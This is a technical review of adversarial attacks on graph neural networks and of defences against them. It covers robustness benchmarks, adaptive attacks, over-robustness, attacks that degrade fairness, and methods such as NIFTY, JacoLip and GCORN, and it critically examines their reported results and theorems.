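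The study tested seven attacks: Nettack, five other published attacks (FGA, PGD, PR-BCD, SGA and GOttack) and its own simple baseline. The results cover nine defences, although the abstract mentions eight, as well as four undefended networks and six graphs. Each combination used five data splits, with three training runs per split. Each run attacked 50 nodes that the model had classified correctly: ten with the most neighbours, ten with the fewest, ten with the widest margins, ten with the narrowest and ten chosen at random. The attacker knew the graph and the training labels but not the model, so it planned each attack on a surrogate.

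The table shows the percentage of targets that the model misclassified after one edge changed, from the least to the most successful of the seven attacks. GNNGuard, the strongest defence on these graphs, reduces the influence of edges between dissimilar nodes.

| Graph | GCN, test time | GCN, retrained | GNNGuard, test time | GNNGuard, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 13–32 | 15–33 | 6–8 | 7–10 |
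| Citeseer | 15–35 | 16–36 | 3–5 | 3–6 |
| Pubmed | 11–36 | 10–36 | 3–7 | 4–7 |

For the GCN, the baseline always has the lower figure. The figures for the six published attacks on Cora were between 26 and 32 per cent at test time. Most attacks were slightly more successful after retraining, but retraining can change some predictions even without an attack, so the difference may be partly due to chance.

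Changing more edges brought diminishing returns. Nettack flipped 30 per cent of the GCN's predictions on Cora by changing one edge, 50 per cent with two and 64 per cent with five. GNNGuard's average error over the three citation graphs and all attacks rose from about 5 per cent with one edge to 18 per cent with five. Another defence, RobustGCN, gave no visible protection on average. Its error was 29 per cent with one edge and 56 per cent with five, compared with 28 and 52 per cent for the undefended networks.

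On two graphs of Wikipedia pages, where linked pages often belong to different classes, the ranking of the attacks changed completely. One edge chosen by PR-BCD flipped 70 per cent of a GCN's predictions on the Squirrel graph, while one chosen by Nettack flipped 2 per cent. On the Chameleon graph, GNNGuard had zero error under every attack because it had removed all the edges. This counts as perfect robustness in the benchmark, which attacks only nodes that the model classifies correctly on the clean graph and so does not penalise mistakes there.

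Most of the attacks were too slow or needed too much memory for the sixth graph, a citation network of 169,343 computer science papers. Only SGA, PR-BCD and the baseline finished within the 120-hour limit. SGA, which searches only the area around the target, flipped 37 per cent of the GCN's predictions by changing one edge and 59 per cent by changing five.

Ngo and colleagues tested feature perturbations separately on undefended networks, using the three citation graphs. Nettack was again the most effective attack. Feature attacks succeeded against 95 per cent of nodes with few neighbours and 12 per cent of those with many.

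### How the choice of targets changes the result

Changes to edges also cause more errors for nodes with few neighbours. Averaged over three leading attacks and the four undefended networks, the error on Cora was 88 per cent for nodes with one neighbour, 61 per cent for nodes with five, 31 per cent for nodes with ten and 6 per cent for nodes with 14. It rose to 47 per cent at 12 neighbours, but results for the higher counts varied widely.

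Earlier papers mostly chose 40 target nodes the way the Nettack experiments did, without regard to how many neighbours each node has. Adding the best-connected nodes to the targets lowered the attacks' success by 10 percentage points on average, and by 15 on Pubmed. For PR-BCD against a GCN on Pubmed, with a budget of three edges, the difference was 26 points. Tuning the attacked model shifted results by between −16 and +19 points.

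Predictions for well-connected nodes are harder to flip because one new neighbour among many barely changes an average (see the section on sensitivity), but this protects them only against a fixed number of changes. When the number of allowed changes grew with the number of neighbours, Zügner and colleagues flipped 95 per cent of predictions even for nodes with more than 100 neighbours. Mujkanovic and colleagues likewise found that the number of changes needed to flip a node's prediction is usually proportional to its number of neighbours. Whether a popular account on a social network is safer than an obscure one therefore depends on how hard it is for the attacker to make each fake connection.

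The newer selection doesn't represent the whole graph either. The ten best-connected nodes make up a fifth of the targets, as do the ten with the narrowest margins, but ten nodes are less than half a per cent of Cora. The 32 per cent figure is an average over these targets, so it doesn't mean that one edge can flip 32 per cent of all predictions on Cora.

### A baseline that ignores the model

The baseline, L¹D-RND, needs no surrogate or gradients. For each change, it adds or removes an edge with equal probability. To add one, it draws a random sample of nodes and links the target to the one with the most neighbours. To remove one, it samples the target's neighbours and disconnects the one whose surroundings have the largest total feature values. It takes 0.2 seconds to attack 50 nodes in Cora, compared with 20 seconds for Nettack and 159 for PR-BCD.

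This attack was the weakest against an undefended GCN, but against defended models on the citation graphs it was the strongest in 19 of 45 comparisons at test time and 18 of 45 after retraining. Against GRAND, a defence that trains on randomly altered copies of the features, it was the strongest in 26 of 30.

Ngo and colleagues suggest that a well-connected neighbour brings in messages from many other nodes, and that defences are designed for more carefully optimised attacks. The first suggestion does not fit a GCN well, because a GCN gives such a neighbour a low weight, which may be why the baseline did poorly there. The second seems more plausible. The published attacks choose edges that would harm a surrogate without defences, and a defence may filter out those edges. If so, the baseline's success is due more to the other attacks being poorly suited to a defended model than to its own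 strength.

### Attacks that adapt to the defence

Mujkanovic and colleagues objected that almost every paper on defences had tested them with attacks built for an ordinary GCN. They chose seven popular defences before running any experiments, and designed attacks for each with full knowledge of the model, its weights and its defence.

Some defences took little effort to break. Jaccard-GCN deletes edges between nodes with dissimilar features, so an attacker can get around it by adding edges between sufficiently similar nodes. The researchers had a first working attack in about half an hour. SVD-GCN, which replaces the adjacency matrix with a simplified approximation, took three days. The approximation's gradients were too unstable to use, so the researchers replaced it with a formula that has more stable gradients and favours edges likely to survive the approximation. Changing 2 per cent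 of Cora-ML's edges reduced SVD-GCN's accuracy to below 24 per cent.

To compare defences without fixing a budget, they plotted accuracy against the number of changes and measured the area under the curve. For attacks on the whole graph, they counted only the area above the accuracy of a perceptron that ignores edges, because below that accuracy the perceptron is the better choice. Adaptive attacks reduced the area by 40 per cent on average. Almost half of the defences did worse than a plain GCN, and most of the others made little difference. GRAND and a defence that replaces the mean with a softened median kept an advantage in some settings. GNNGuard did not, and deleting edges worked unusually well against it. This makes sense because GNNGuard filters out suspicious edges but cannot restore missing ones.

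The 2026 benchmark addresses only a small part of this objection. Ngo and colleagues ran one attack, PR-BCD, directly against defended models, and the results differed only marginally from those of the version planned on a surrogate model. They left out attacks designed around a particular defence's mechanism, because in practice neither side knows the other's method. Mujkanovic and colleagues accept that a real attacker is unlikely to know everything. But the small differences for PR-BCD are weak evidence of robustness, because PR-BCD follows gradients and a defence that deletes edges below a threshold can leave it without a useful one. Before attacking such defences, Mujkanovic and colleagues had to switch off or replace the parts that caused this problem.

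A better attack could therefore raise GNNGuard's error on Cora above 6 to 8 per cent. It would be easy to measure the increase for a single edge change after training, because a node in Cora has only 2,707 possible edges of its own and an attacker could try each of them on the defended model. Mujkanovic and colleagues used a greedy search of this kind, and it was usually their most effective attack on single nodes.

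### Is every flip an error?

All these experiments count a changed prediction as a mistake, which assumes that the right answer has stayed the same. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* tests this assumption on synthetic graphs where the probability of every edge and feature is known. Each graph has 1,000 nodes in two classes. An edge joins two nodes of the same class with probability 0.63 per cent and two nodes of different classes with probability 0.15 per cent, which gives about as many edges per node as in Cora. The features of the two classes follow bell curves whose centres are $K$ standard deviations apart, so a larger $K$ makes the features more informative.

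The researchers use these probabilities to compute the most likely class of a newly added node, which they treat as its true label. Suppose a new node has three neighbours, all in class A, and its features favour neither class. Each neighbour multiplies the odds by $0.63/0.15 = 4.2$, so the odds are about 74 to 1 in favour of A. If an attacker adds four neighbours from class B, the odds become 4.2 to 1 in favour of B. A model that still predicts A is now wrong, but a standard robustness test would count its prediction as a success. The paper calls this over-robustness.

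Usual budgets often allow such changes. The table shows the percentage of nodes whose most likely class changes when the researchers use the whole budget to add neighbours from the other class. The bottom row shows the best possible accuracy without edges.

| Budget | $K=0.5$ | $K=1$ | $K=3$ | $K=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 edge | 11 | 9 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 3 edges | 54 | 47 | 14 | 2 |
| Number of neighbours | 60 | 55 | 22 | 3 |
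| Number of neighbours plus two | 100 | 99 | 52 | 9 |
| Accuracy from features alone | 59 | 68 | 93 | 99 |

The fourth row uses the budget from the original Nettack experiments. On synthetic graphs with weak features, this budget is large enough to change the correct label of practically every node.

To measure over-robustness, the researchers divide the number of edge changes that a prediction withstands by the node's number of neighbours, and average this over all test nodes. They call the result $R(f)$ for a model $f$. $R(f,g)$ is the same average, but it counts only changes that leave the most likely class, given by the ideal classifier $g$, as it was. Then

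$$R^{\text{over}} = 1 - \frac{R(f,g)}{R(f)}$$

Suppose a node has four neighbours and a model keeps its prediction through four changes, but the node's most likely class stays the same only through the first two. For this node alone, $R(f) = 1$, $R(f,g) = 0.5$ and $R^{\text{over}} = 0.5$, so half of the apparent robustness comes from keeping the prediction after the most likely class has changed.

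With $K = 0.5$ and a budget equal to the number of neighbours, 30.3 per cent of a GCN's measured robustness was over-robustness. Combining the GCN with label propagation, which spreads the known labels along the edges, reduced this to 20.9 per cent without lowering accuracy. These figures come from a deliberately weak attack that links the target to nodes of the other class with very similar features. A GCN takes the new neighbours' features as input but not their labels, so the new links barely affect its prediction. Under Nettack, the share was 11.4 per cent.

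Two results on real data also seem to conflict because they used different attacks. In the earlier one, a typical Cora-ML node with one neighbour kept its prediction through more than ten edge changes under a version of the weak attack, but stronger attacks flip the predictions for most such nodes in the benchmark. The researchers suspect that some of the most stable predictions on Cora-ML are over-robust, but they can't measure this because the true probabilities are unknown. On synthetic graphs, ordinary robustness scores rank models in the same order as scores that allow for changed labels when the attack is strong.

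Whether a flip is an error also depends on how the edge was created. The ideal classifier treats every new edge as genuine evidence. If Ana co-signs loans with four people who default, her risk has probably risen, and the bank's model should take the new edges into account. If someone forged those records, her risk hasn't changed, and the model should ignore them. Most attack papers study forged edges, such as false citations added to a paper, which don't change its topic. But a model's only input is the graph, so it cannot respond to genuine edges while ignoring identical forged ones.

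Small budgets and informative features both reduce the problem. On the synthetic graphs, changing one edge altered the most likely class of at most 14 per cent of nodes, even when the features were almost useless. On the credit and bail graphs, a perceptron without edges is at least as accurate as a GCN, so these graphs resemble the synthetic graphs with a large $K$. If changing one or two edges flips a loan decision on the credit graph, the new decision is probably a mistake.

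## Can small changes make predictions unfair while accuracy holds?

Yes, but the evidence is much stronger for group fairness than for individual fairness. *Adversarial Attacks on Fairness of Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which changing at most 5 per cent of the edges in a social network widened a GCN's demographic parity gap from 8 to 45 percentage points, while accuracy fell by little more than one point. FATE, an attack that can target individual fairness, had much weaker effects, and when few changes were allowed, random edges did at least as much damage.

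### Why accuracy doesn't reveal the attack

Accuracy depends on how many errors a model makes, regardless of whom they affect. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for loans, and half of each group would repay. A bank's model wrongly refuses ten good applicants from each group and makes no other mistakes, so it approves 40 men and 40 women. After an attack, the model still wrongly refuses ten women, but it now approves every man who would repay and ten who would default, for a total of 60 men and 40 women. Accuracy is 90 per cent both times, but the parity gap, the difference between the two groups' approval rates, has grown from 0 to 20 percentage points.

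Individual fairness can get worse even if no predicted label changes. Suppose a bank approves loans for applicants who score above 0.5. Ivo and Jana have a similarity of 1, both would repay, and the model scores them 0.60 and 0.55. If an attack raises Ivo's score to 0.95, the bank still approves both, but their contribution to the InFoRM bias, the similarity-weighted sum of squared differences between scores, rises from 0.0025 to 0.16. This harms Jana if the score also determines her interest rate, but not if the bank uses it only to approve or reject loans.

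Most of these attacks are poisoning attacks. This gives the attacker a further advantage, because the bank trains only on the altered graph and may have no earlier accuracy or fairness figures to compare with the new ones.

### How FATE chooses edges

Kang, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive Fairness Attacks on Graphs via Meta Learning*, describe FATE as an optimisation problem with two levels:

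$$\max_{\tilde{G}}\; b(Y, \Theta^*, F) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Theta^* = \arg\min_{\Theta}\, \ell(\tilde{G}, Y, \Theta), \quad d(G, \tilde{G}) \le B$$

At the lower level, a model with weights $\Theta$ trains as usual on the altered graph $\tilde{G}$, minimising its ordinary loss $\ell$. At the upper level, the attacker changes at most $B$ edges, looking for the altered graph that makes the trained model's outputs $Y$ as biased as possible. The bias measure $b$ can be any differentiable function, and $F$ holds the information required to compute it. To attack individual fairness, FATE uses the InFoRM bias for $b$ and the similarity matrix for $F$.

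Kang and colleagues credit the lower level with keeping the attack deceptive, because the model still learns to predict well. The attack also depends on an assumption they state in an appendix: bias and the ordinary loss are separate enough for an attacker to raise the first without much affecting the second. The lower level alone can't guarantee accuracy, since Metattack has the same one and still drives accuracy down through an upper level designed to increase errors. FATE's upper level isn't designed to do that, but nothing in the formula prevents errors either, so the assumption is needed.

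The attacker knows the graph, the features and the training labels but not the bank's model, so FATE works on a surrogate, a two-layer GCN without nonlinearities. It repeats four steps:

1. Train the surrogate on the current graph.
2. Estimate how the bias would respond to a change in each entry of the adjacency matrix. Instead of following this effect back through every training step, as Metattack does, FATE saves time with the approximation $\nabla_A b \approx \nabla_\Theta b \cdot \nabla_A \Theta$, which keeps only the effect that passes through the final weights.
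3. Multiply each estimate by $1 - 2A_{ij}$, which is 1 for a missing edge and −1 for an existing one. An estimate of −0.2 for an existing edge becomes 0.2, because deleting the edge should raise the bias.
4. Flip the edges with the highest scores.

Most of the experiments used only three rounds. The first flipped one edge, and the other two split the rest of the budget. On the bail graph, even the smallest budget meant two batches of about 7,800 edges each. FATE scores all the edges in a batch before flipping any of them, so it cannot account for how the flips affect one another.

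### What FATE did to individual fairness

Kang and colleagues tested FATE on the bail graph and on two samples from Pokec, a Slovak social network. Pokec-n has 6,185 users and 15,321 friendships, and Pokec-z has 7,659 users and 20,550 friendships. The task in both is to predict a user's field of work. Two nodes counted as similar if they shared many neighbours in the original graph. Budgets ran from 5 to 25 per cent of the edges, which is small in proportion to the graph but amounts to 766 to 3,830 edges in Pokec-n and roughly 15,600 to 78,000 in the bail graph.

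The table covers all five budgets and two versions of FATE, one that only adds edges and one that may also delete them. InFoRM-GNN is a GCN trained with a penalty on the InFoRM bias. Micro F1 equals accuracy when every node has exactly one label.

| Model and graph | Bias before | Bias after | Micro F1 before | Micro F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, Pokec-n | 0.9 | 1.1–1.7 | 67.5 | 67.3–68.2 |
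| GCN, Pokec-z | 2.6 | 2.7–3.1 | 68.4 | 68.6–69.3 |
| GCN, bail | 7.2 | 7.6–8.2 | 93.1 | 92.9–93.1 |
| InFoRM-GNN, Pokec-n | 0.5 | 0.5–0.6 | 68.0 | 67.9–68.7 |
| InFoRM-GNN, Pokec-z | 0.5 | 0.6–0.7 | 68.4 | 68.7–69.4 |
| InFoRM-GNN, bail | 1.7 | 1.5–1.7 | 92.8 | 92.6–92.8 |

Accuracy held, as intended. The plain GCN's average bias rose in all 30 combinations of graph, budget and version, but often by less than the variation between training runs. On Pokec-z, for example, the largest increase was 0.5, less than the standard deviation of 0.7 before the attack. Larger budgets didn't reliably cause more bias.

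FATE compares less well with random edges than Kang and colleagues suggest. With a budget of 5 per cent, adding edges at random raised the GCN's bias to 1.6 on Pokec-n, 3.4 on Pokec-z and 8.0 on the bail graph, slightly more than either version of FATE did on each graph. It lowered F1 by one point on the bail graph and did not lower it on the other two. With a budget of 25 per cent, random edges lowered the bias on Pokec-z and the bail graph, whereas FATE still raised it. FATE's advantage is therefore that it works more consistently, at least on these graphs. It is hard to judge how consistently, because the researchers made only one altered graph per setting and trained five models on it.

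Even after the attack, InFoRM-GNN's bias never exceeded 0.7 on the Pokec graphs, which is less than the GCN's bias before any attack. The penalty lowered F1 by at most 0.3 points on the original graphs. On the bail graph, FATE did not raise the bias at all. Kang and colleagues suggest that this is because the graph's edges already record similarity, so the penalty also helps the model learn useful representations.

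The penalty used a similarity matrix that FATE had not altered, which a bank might not have. A bank that computes similarities from the altered graph would be training its model against corrupted similarities. An attacker who changes the matrix itself, as described earlier, can even lower the measured bias.

### Attacks on group fairness

Hussain, Cao and colleagues (2022) describe the earliest and simplest of the group attacks in *Adversarial Inter-Group Link Injection Degrades the Fairness of Graph Neural Networks*. The attack adds random links between two chosen sets of nodes, and it was most effective when the linked nodes differed in both class and demographic group.

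In the loan example, an attacker would link women who repay to men who default. Averaging over neighbours then makes these women look riskier and these men look safer, so the model wrongly refuses more women and wrongly approves more men. Both kinds of error widen the gap. Hussain and colleagues express this as

$$\Delta \mathrm{SPD} = \frac{\Delta FP_{\text{men}}}{n_{\text{men}}} + \frac{\Delta FN_{\text{women}}}{n_{\text{women}}}$$

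where SPD is the approval rate of men minus that of women, $\Delta FP$ and $\Delta FN$ are the extra wrongful approvals and refusals, and $n$ is the size of each group. The formula ignores any effect on people who receive no new links.

The attack budgets ranged from 5 to 30 per cent of the edges. On a much larger sample of Pokec-z, with 67,435 users, a budget of 10 per cent brought a GCN's parity gap to about 20 points with no significant loss of accuracy. A similar gap in favour of the other group required a budget of 20 per cent, because the attack first had to cancel that group's existing disadvantage. PR-BCD, an attack designed to reduce accuracy, lowered it sharply but had little effect on the gap.

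The direction of the links may explain why later tests of this attack look inconsistent. When Kang and colleagues tried it on their smaller Pokec-z graph, adding 5 per cent more edges reduced the gap from 6.6 to 2.2 points, but adding 20 per cent widened it to 25.4. An attack that favours the disadvantaged group would produce this pattern, because it would first close the gap and then open one in that group's favour.

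Zhang and colleagues' own attack, G-FairAttack, explicitly limits the damage to accuracy. For each candidate edge, it computes how adding or removing that edge would change the surrogate model's parity gap and its loss on the training nodes. It then picks the edge that widens the gap most after a deduction for any change in the loss. The surrogate is trained with a fairness penalty so that it resembles a victim model trained to be fair. The attack could change up to 5 per cent of the edges, or 1 per cent on the credit defaulter graph.

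The next table shows the parity gap, in percentage points, for models trained on the original graph and on the altered graph. FairGNN trains a GNN to make the sensitive attribute hard for a second network to predict. EDITS adjusts the features and edges before training to make the groups more alike.

| Model | Facebook | Pokec-z | Credit defaulter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 6.3 → 15.0 | 8.4 → 6.2 | 10.6 → 10.9 |
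| GCN with a parity penalty | 4.6 → 15.7 | 1.6 → 7.8 | 1.5 → 2.3 |
| FairGNN | 2.7 → 10.6 | 0.8 → 3.9 | 4.8 → 5.9 |
| EDITS | 1.4 → 6.2 | 3.3 → 4.9 | 7.2 → 8.1 |

Fairness training gave little protection on the Facebook dataset. After the attack, a GCN trained with a parity penalty was as unfair as one trained without the penalty. The attack was somewhat noticeable there, because three of the four models lost about two points of accuracy. Limiting the change in a surrogate's training loss evidently doesn't guarantee that a different model stays accurate on new nodes.

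A version of Metattack that maximises the parity gap did far more damage to the plain GCN than G-FairAttack did, raising the gap from 8 to 45 points on Pokec-z. But G-FairAttack was stronger in five of six comparisons on models trained to be fair. Metattack ran out of memory on the credit defaulter graph.

All these attacks assume that someone can create or delete links between other people's accounts. *Are Your Models Still Fair?* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2024) considers an attacker who can only register fake accounts and link them to real ones. The attack, NIFA, first finds people whose predictions are uncertain by running a GCN many times with different weights randomly switched off and selecting the nodes whose outputs vary most. These nodes are probably close to the decision boundary. Each fake account then links only to selected people from one demographic group, which helps make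 the groups' representations more different. Finally, NIFA adjusts the fake accounts' features to widen the gap between the groups' average outputs while keeping the ordinary loss low.

Luo and colleagues report that adding fake accounts equal to 1 per cent of the labelled nodes seriously damaged the fairness of ordinary GNNs and of models trained to be fair, with little loss of accuracy. This 1 per cent isn't directly comparable to a percentage of edges. On a platform with 10,000 labelled users, for example, it would mean 100 fake accounts, which would add 5,000 edges if each had 50 links.

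### Which edges the attacks add

The attacks share no pattern that a defender could filter out. Hussain and colleagues' most effective strategy links people who differ in both class and group. FATE also mostly adds edges, but when it targets individual fairness it tends to join nodes of the same class, especially the smaller class. Such links usually help a GNN classify those nodes, which would explain why accuracy sometimes rose slightly. They could still increase bias by making the prediction for one member of a similar pair more confident than the prediction for the other, as with Ivo and Jana.

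The kinds of connections G-FairAttack changes vary by dataset. When it poisoned the credit defaulter graph, 39 per cent of its changes involved pairs of people of the same class and group, and 14 per cent involved pairs who differed in both. On Pokec-z, all four combinations of same or different class and same or different group were about equally common. NIFA's fake accounts connect people of the same group indirectly, so a filter that checks only for suspicious links between groups would miss them.

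### What defenders have tried

Most of the defences in these experiments are fairness methods that were not designed to withstand attacks. Hussain and colleagues found that FairGNN and NIFTY became less fair under link injection, even though NIFTY trains on randomly altered edges and flipped sensitive attributes. Training on random alterations does not prepare a model well for links that all shift its predictions in the same direction. The researchers also tried DropEdge, which removes random edges during training, and a version that removes only links between people who differ in class and group, but neither made a significant difference.

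EDITS did better against link injection, perhaps because EDITS itself changes edges. When the attack came after training, the parity gap on Pokec-z stayed at 1.9 points, but G-FairAttack raised it to 4.3. Against FATE, Kang and colleagues propose that a GNN sample each node's neighbours selectively, taking account of their classes, but they didn't test this. ELEGANT, discussed later, instead certifies a limit on unfairness.

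These four papers date from 2022 to 2024, so their results describe the models and defences of that time. The results are also hard to compare. "Pokec-z" has 67,435 nodes in one paper and 7,659 in another. Training settings differ even within Zhang and colleagues' paper, so a plain GCN on the unaltered Pokec-z graph is 67 per cent accurate in the experiments with attacks after training and 62 per cent accurate in those with poisoning. That difference is larger than any loss of accuracy the attacks caused in the same model on this graph. The 2026 benchmark by Ngo and colleagues standardised such settings for attacks that cause misclassification, but it measures success by the share of wrong predictions, which cannot detect a change in who receives them.

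## Which training methods limit how far a representation can move?

A training method can limit how far a changed feature moves a representation, either by adding a penalty to the loss or by constraining the weight matrices. NIFTY does both, JacoLip uses a penalty, and GCORN constrains the weights. All three protect less against changed edges, and the evidence for that protection comes from experiments rather than useful bounds. Other defences give less weight to suspicious edges or train the GNN on perturbed graphs.

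### NIFTY

Agarwal and colleagues treat counterfactual fairness and stability as one aim, so their method, NIFTY, trains a GNN to give each person similar representations in the original graph and in altered copies. To make a noisy copy, NIFTY adds random noise to each non-sensitive feature with 10 per cent probability and removes each edge with 0.1 per cent probability. To make a counterfactual copy, it changes the sensitive attribute, for example from female to male.

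With $z_u$ for the original representation of node $u$ and $\tilde{z}_u$ for its representation in an altered copy, the penalty is

$$\mathcal{L}_s = \mathbb{E}_u\left[\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(D\big(t(z_u), \mathrm{sg}(\tilde{z}_u)\big) + D\big(t(\tilde{z}_u), \mathrm{sg}(z_u)\big)\Big)\right]$$

Here $t$ is a small extra layer trained to turn one representation into the other, and sg means that training treats the vector in brackets as fixed. $D$ is the cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between two vectors, so it does not penalize a change in length alone. The full loss is $(1-\lambda)\mathcal{L}_c + \lambda\mathcal{L}_s$, where $\mathcal{L}_c$ is the ordinary classification loss and $\lambda$ is 0.6 in the experiments.

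NIFTY also changes the layers. Agarwal and colleagues write a layer as

$$h_u^{k} = \sigma\Big(W_a^k h_u^{k-1} + W_n^k \sum_{v \in N(u)} h_v^{k-1}\Big)$$

with one weight matrix for the node itself and another for its neighbours $N(u)$. They divide $W_a^k$ by its spectral norm, so that it cannot lengthen any vector, but they leave $W_n^k$ as it is. Their theorem then states that a node's representation moves by at most $\prod_k \|W_a^k\|$ times the change in the node's own features and edges.

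The theorem is false for this layer. Suppose there is one layer and one feature, $W_a$ is 1 and $W_n$ is 5. Ana's feature is 1.0 and that of Ben, her only neighbour, is 0.8, so her representation is $1.0 + 5 \times 0.8 = 5$. If the edge disappears, her representation falls to 1, a movement of 4. The theorem's bound on the movement is 1, because one entry in her list of edges has changed by 1. Agarwal and colleagues drop the neighbours' term from the proof on the grounds that an edge rarely disappears, but this only makes large movements rare during training and does not limit their size. In a dense graph, losing an edge is not even very rare. In the credit defaulter graph, a node with the average 96 neighbours loses at least one in about one copy in eleven.

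The theorem can also fail for features. With two of these layers, a change of 1 in Ana's feature moves Ben's representation by 5 after the first layer, and the second layer multiplies that change by 5 again and passes it back to Ana. Together with the direct effect, her representation can move by 26. The experiments used a single GNN layer, so they had no such return path. A standard GCN also avoids the problem, because it applies the same matrix to a node and its neighbours. Normalising that matrix gives the feature bound derived earlier, with $P = 1$.

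Even where the bound holds, it does not establish counterfactual fairness. Flipping a binary attribute changes the input by 1, so the bound allows the representation to move by up to 1, whereas Agarwal and colleagues' definition requires that the representation not move at all.

### How much NIFTY improves

On average, NIFTY reduced unfairness by 92.01 per cent and instability by 60.87 per cent, relative to the same architectures without it. Agarwal and colleagues measured unfairness as the share of test nodes whose predicted label changes when the sensitive attribute flips. Instability is the share whose label changes when random noise is added to the features. The averages cover three graphs and five architectures. The results for a GCN, in per cent, were:

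| Graph | Labels changed by a flip, GCN → NIFTY | Labels changed by noise, GCN → NIFTY | AUROC, GCN → NIFTY |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 21.4 → 1.1 | 11.8 → 4.5 | 74.0 → 70.3 |
| Recidivism (bail) | 9.0 → 0.8 | 22.0 → 13.3 | 86.5 → 81.4 |
| Credit defaulter | 2.0 → 0.6 | 5.6 → 1.0 | 73.0 → 71.9 |

On the bail graph, three of the five architectures lost between five and ten points of AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, although Agarwal and colleagues conclude that NIFTY does not sacrifice predictive performance. The gain in stability also differed widely between graphs. It averaged about 88 per cent on the credit defaulter graph and only 25 per cent on the bail graph.

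An experiment on the bail graph separated the two parts of the method:

| Version | Labels changed by a flip | Labels changed by noise | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GCN | 9.0 | 22.0 | 86.5 |
| Normalised weights only | 2.6 | 13.7 | 80.0 |
| Penalty only | 1.6 | 14.0 | 84.8 |
| Both | 0.8 | 13.3 | 81.4 |

The penalty alone achieved most of the improvement. Normalising the weights as well made the model a little fairer but hardly more stable, and tripled the loss in AUROC.

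Both tests are easy to pass. A model that doesn't use the gender column would have an unfairness score of zero, even if it discriminated through income. NIFTY seems to do more than ignore the column, because it reduced the demographic parity gap by 44 per cent on average. For the GCN on the credit defaulter graph, however, the gap rose from 10.8 to 12.4 points. The stability test uses random noise, which rarely points in the direction that moves the output most. With the German credit graph's 27 features, a random change typically has only about a fifth of its length ($1/\sqrt{27}$) in any given direction. A deliberate change of the same length could therefore move the output several times as far.

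### JacoLip

Instead of comparing altered copies, Jia, Zhang and Vosoughi (2024), in *Aligning Relational Learning with Lipschitz Fairness*, penalise the derivatives of the model's outputs. With $y_u$ for the output for node $u$, their method JacoLip minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_c + \mu \max_u \left\|\frac{\partial y_u}{\partial x_u}\right\|_F$$

where $\mu$ sets the weight of the penalty. For each node, the norm combines the derivatives of every output with respect to every feature of that node. The penalty is the largest of these norms, so it targets the node that reacts most strongly to its own features.

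JacoLip can be added to ordinary training or to another fairness method. Jia and colleagues combined it with REDRESS, which trains a GNN to rank nodes in the right order (explained in the next section). The table gives accuracy and NDCG@10, which measures individual fairness by ranking, for a GCN with feature-based similarity.

| Training | ACM | Coauthor-CS | Coauthor-Phy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.5 / 47.3 | 90.6 / 50.8 | 94.8 / 34.8 |
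| JacoLip | 72.4 / 49.8 | 90.7 / 55.4 | 94.6 / 37.3 |
| REDRESS | 71.8 / 49.1 | 90.7 / 55.0 | 94.6 / 43.6 |
| REDRESS with JacoLip | 71.9 / 53.6 | 90.6 / 68.2 | 94.5 / 49.4 |

JacoLip improved fairness on all three graphs with almost no loss of accuracy. Used on its own, it raised NDCG@10 by 2.5 to 4.5 points. This gain is modest compared with the differences between laboratories. For an ordinary GCN on ACM, Zhu and colleagues measured 33.3, which is 14 points lower than in the JacoLip experiments. On the Facebook graph, a training step took 0.297 seconds with JacoLip and 0.284 seconds without it.

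The penalty leaves out most of what a Lipschitz bound on the whole network must cover, although Jia and colleagues present it as a practical substitute for one. For a two-layer GCN without nonlinearities, Ana's walk weights in the earlier example were 0.42 for herself, 0.34 for Ben and 0.14 for Carla, and the penalty counts only the 0.42. It omits far more for a hub such as Eva, who had co-signed loans with 100 people. In a single layer, she has a weight of 0.01 on her own features and weights totalling about 7 on those of her neighbours.

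The penalty also measures only the effect of very small feature changes around the values in the training graph. It does not measure the effect of changing edges, because the derivatives hold the edges fixed. It therefore does not give a worst-case bound for any perturbation budget.

Jia and colleagues argue for restricting the penalty to a node's own features because derivatives with respect to every node's features would take a lot of computation, and because fairness concerns similar nodes, whose difference is like a small perturbation. However, two nodes with the same features can still get different predictions if their neighbours differ. Zhu and colleagues found the least fairness where nodes with similar features had different neighbourhoods, and the penalty does not account for this difference.

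Unlike the formula, the code in the paper's appendix adds up the outputs of all nodes before taking derivatives, so it measures how each person's features affect the total. Eva's features would then have a weight of about 7 instead of 0.01. The total also includes other people's responses, but responses with opposite signs can cancel out. If the experiments used this code, they did not test the penalty in the formula.

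Smaller derivatives also need not improve NDCG@10. Dividing every output by ten makes the derivatives ten times smaller but leaves every ranking unchanged. On Coauthor-CS, a strong penalty lowered NDCG@10, which was 50.8 with ordinary training, 68.3 with $\mu = 0.0001$, 49.0 with $\mu = 0.01$ and 37.7 with $\mu = 0.1$.

NDCG@10 was still 66.3 when the penalty was very weak, with $\mu$ at 0.000001. These runs probably included REDRESS, since their best values match those for the combination. REDRESS alone had scored only 55.0, so some of the gain may come from differences in training other than the penalty. The penalty had a clearer effect when similarity was based on structure, where the score fell from 31.8 to 19.4 as $\mu$ shrank from 0.0001 to 0.000001.

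### GCORN

Constraining the weights limits the response to every input, not just to those in the training graph. In an early method of this kind, Arghal and colleagues cap the frequency response of each graph filter at a value $c$. After each training step, they adjust the filter's coefficients to bring the response back under the cap. To make this fast, they leave an orthogonal matrix out of the calculation. Such a matrix preserves Euclidean length but not the size of the largest entry, so for a filter with $K$ coefficients the adjustment guarantees only a response of at most $\sqrt{K}c$, which is twice the intended cap when $K = 4$.

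GCORN, from Abbahaddou and colleagues, keeps the weight matrices of a GCN close to orthonormal. The columns of an orthonormal matrix have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, so its spectral norm is 1. If every layer's weight matrix is orthonormal, $P = 1$, and the representations together move by at most the size of the feature change.

Dividing a matrix by its spectral norm, as NIFTY does, gives the same bound as replacing it with the nearest orthonormal matrix, but can weaken useful signals. If a matrix scales one direction by 4 and another by 0.4, dividing by the norm leaves factors of 1 and 0.1. The nearest orthonormal matrix has a factor of 1 in both directions.

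To find this matrix, GCORN repeats a correction from 1971 by Björck and Bowie. In its simplest form it is

$$\hat{W}_{k+1} = \hat{W}_k\left(I + \tfrac{1}{2}Q_k\right), \qquad Q_k = I - \hat{W}_k^\top \hat{W}_k$$

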